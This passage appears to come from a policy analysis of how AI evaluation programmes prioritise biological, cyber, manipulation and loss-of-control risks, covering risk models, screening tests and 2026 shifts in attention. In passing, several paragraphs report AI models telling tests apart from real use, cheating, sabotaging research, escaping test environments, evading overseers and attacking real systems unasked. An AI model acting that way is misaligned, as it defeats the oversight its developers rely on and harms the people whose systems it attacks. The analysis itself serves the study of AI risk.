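Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that o3's result should have raised the risk to about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The second group may have been less worried, or people may overestimate how much a test result will change their minds. The middle half of the second group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median doesn't show how much they disagreed.

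Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went further and built a model of one narrow danger, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. It has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of training
- how many of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- how many would be caught or stopped
- how many would try in a given year
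- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti compared a world without such AI help to one where AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers draw up workable plans. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths per year rose from 2,000 (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 2,000 and 8,000.

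These two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because Righetti worked on both studies. They are also too uncertain to show which of two areas deserves more effort when the two are close. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI help is 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. In the worked example, a factor of three was enough to change which test was better.

The model is more useful for deciding what to measure next. A laboratory trial can estimate how many graduates could make a virus with an AI model's help. Active Site's trial found no gain, and its margin of error barely reached a gain of 10 percentage points, although most of its participants were undergraduates and the virus was harmless. But no test of an AI model can show how many capable people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti's estimate for biologists with laboratory PhDs is about three in ten million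 a year. If the true figure is ten times higher, the risk from that group is ten times higher too, whatever AI models can do. Some of the effort put into assessing biological risk should therefore go to studying terrorists.

### Putting numbers on cyber risk

Cyberattacks offer far more history to draw on. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. They then estimated how these factors would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests.

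Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The work was slow because the full scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. One expert gave a figure well below the starting level, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude to simulate five experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

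The best models of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, the risk appeared to fall, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than those it started from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. That seems right, because the models they had in mind solved 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other, and today's models are much stronger.

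One of their results still gives evaluators a good reason to build a test of social engineering. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, but neither hacking test measures how well a model deceives people. The researchers had no suitable test of this ability, so they had to infer it from scores on technical puzzles. AI therefore seemed to help most in one of the scenarios with the least relevant evidence.

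These studies would be hard to use to divide a budget between biology and cyber. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, and mostly report how many times higher the risk becomes in each scenario. Someone would have to put both sets of results on the same scale, and the division would depend heavily on the value they chose for a life.

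Both models also cover only dangers already described. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risk, argues that any rigorous estimate must begin by identifying what could happen. A programme that divided all its effort according to such models would put none into looking for new dangers.

### How strong the evidence is in each area

Areas differ in how dangerous they are and in how much evaluators already know about them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as uneven. They reviewed research published before December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

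| Area | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and states use AI in their attacks | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
| Biological weapons | Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How much this helps someone who is trying to make a weapon |
| Chemical weapons | Models can give relevant information | Most of the rest, since evaluators have paid chemistry less attention |
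| Manipulation | Models change people's beliefs in experiments | Whether manipulation by AI is widespread or effective in ordinary life |
| Loss of control | Models increasingly tell tests apart from real use | Whether and how models could escape control in future |

The gaps need different kinds of work. Another cyber test cannot show whether AI has caused more attacks. Investigators would need good records of real incidents, because a rise in reported attacks might have other causes, such as better detection. For manipulation, evaluators need studies of what people do outside paid experiments. Biology is harder, since there are few real attacks to study. Researchers who run or publish realistic tests may also break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

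Part of this assessment is now out of date. When Bengio and colleagues wrote it, they knew of no cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Evidence about loss of control was also largely theoretical or experimental at the time, and evaluators now have several real incidents to examine.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. In areas where this gap is large, more tests of the same kind will not close it, and the programme would do better to spend the money on a smaller number of realistic studies.

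### Cheap tests and deep studies

OpenAI's 2025 framework divides its testing into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests with trigger scores the company sets in advance. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside groups. OpenAI introduced the split because it was releasing better models more often and could not repeat every expensive study for each release.

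Every model the framework covers has to take the automated tests. If it stays below all the trigger scores, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that no more work is needed. If it reaches any of them, the group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, or ask for a deep dive first. The British institute's three tiers work in much the same way.

Screening models with automated tests saves a lot of work if the tests are good. Suppose a company makes 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. On average, the tests would flag between five and six models a year, so the company would need to study only about a quarter of its models in depth. It would miss an average of one dangerous model every five years. If the tests caught only 60% of dangerous models, it would miss four every five years.

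The company might never find out which of these situations it was in, because nobody looks closely at the models that pass. The British institute called how well results from a cheap tier predict those from an expensive one an open scientific question. The best way to find out is to run some in-depth studies on models that passed the cheap tests. OpenAI's framework provides for "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but doesn't specify how often.

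Experience so far suggests that simpler tests can either understate or overstate the danger. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI reported that its suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests often failed to show a model's full capabilities, so it also had teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model, partly to find out how little human help it needed to complete a task. In biology, the simpler tests may have been too alarming. o3 outscored 94% of experts on the virology questions, which suggested that models could be excellent laboratory advisers, but the beginners in Active Site's trial did no better with models than without them.

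Screening also stops working when it flags every model, and the novice-level biology tests now flag nearly all of them. A company then has to write harder tests or study every important model in depth.

Evaluators can make the low-effort tier of tests take even less effort. In 2026 the AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This matters most in cyber, where long tasks use a lot of computing power.

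### Do programmes test what is easy to measure?

Critics can fairly suspect that evaluators focus on the dangers that are easiest to test rather than the most serious ones. At least one company more or less says so in a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' policies. The company prioritises capabilities by their potential impact and "how feasibly they can be measured and monitored". Because the company did not explain how it weighed these factors, the review gave it 10% for how well it prioritised severe and probable risks.

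OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports the charge that evaluators favor what is easy to measure, since one of its reasons for not tracking them is that the risk is hard to measure. Other areas fit the charge less well. Loss of control gets a lot of attention even though it is very hard to measure. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure, and experiments have done so with tens of thousands of people, yet OpenAI stopped tracking it. Chemistry questions are no harder to mark than biology questions, but OpenAI puts biology first, saying that biological weapons could do more damage.

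The bias toward easier measurements seems stronger within areas than between them. Evaluators have tested what models know about viruses far more often than what beginners can do with that knowledge. They have tested hacking on undefended networks more than on defended ones, and persuasion's effect on opinions more than its effect on votes. In each case they had a reason to start with the easier measurement, but it is further from the harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that no existing cyber benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack by itself.

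Evaluators can reply that an unreliable test wastes effort however serious the danger. The worked example supports them, since the test in B was worth more even though A was ten times as dangerous. A poor test can also do harm if a low score reassures people who ought to be worried.

This is a good argument about which tests to run this month, but a weaker one about which tests to develop. A test in area A has only a 1% chance of changing a decision, partly because nobody has built a better test. If two years of research raised that chance to 5%, each test in A would prevent 50 expected deaths, compared with 30 in B. Programmes should therefore keep separate budgets for running tests and developing them, and spend much of the development budget on severe dangers that are badly measured. Otherwise they will keep improving the tests in areas that already have good ones.

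OpenAI's research categories are meant to serve this purpose. It would be easier to judge whether they do if the company published how much it spends on them.

### Where effort moved in 2026

Budgets by area are not public, but the British institute's blog gives some idea of how its attention has changed. None of its posts in 2025 had "cyber" in the title, but ten did between January and late October 2026. About ten more covered models that cheat, sabotage research, escape from test environments or evade their overseers, a subject that was already common in 2025. Only two posts in 2026 had the label for chemistry and biology, and only two had the label for human influence.

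Counting titles is a crude method, because one post may represent a week's work or a year's, and the blog certainly understates the institute's work on dangerous science, much of which is secret. But a rise from none to ten is hard to explain without a real shift towards cyber. The institute has also put money into controlling autonomous models. In February it announced 60 grants for research on alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), for which it and its partners had raised £27 million.

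Google's changes fit the same pattern. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, the company added two of its new early-warning levels in April. One was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other was for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that might let a model undermine human control. Google added none for manipulation. The commentary says the stealth level is arguably the most important one to get right, but that its definition is vague and it is unclear which tests Google would use.

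OpenAI has put much of its new effort into monitoring models while they work. The American government has concentrated on cyber, the only subject of its new classified testing process.

The move towards cyber is easy to justify. Models are improving quickly, OpenAI's Astra has reached the Critical threshold, and the tests are cheap enough to repeat for every model. The tests also affect decisions, and they led OpenAI to pause some of its work on Astra. The case for more work on autonomous behavior rests on the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

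The main cost is likely to be in biology, where the potential harm is even greater. The largest laboratory trial so far tested models from summer 2025. Repeating it twice a year, as one co-author suggests, would cost about $3.8 million, less than a twentieth of the British institute's annual budget. The organisers would still have to find people able to run it.

Whether those trials would be worth the money depends on what they might change. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast that only 7% of the people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. They could easily be wrong, since experts predicted the virology scores so badly. But the leading companies already have safeguards against this danger and would probably keep them after another null result.

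A new trial would matter more for a company about to publish a model's weights, because strong evidence that the model helps beginners make viruses could stop an irreversible release.
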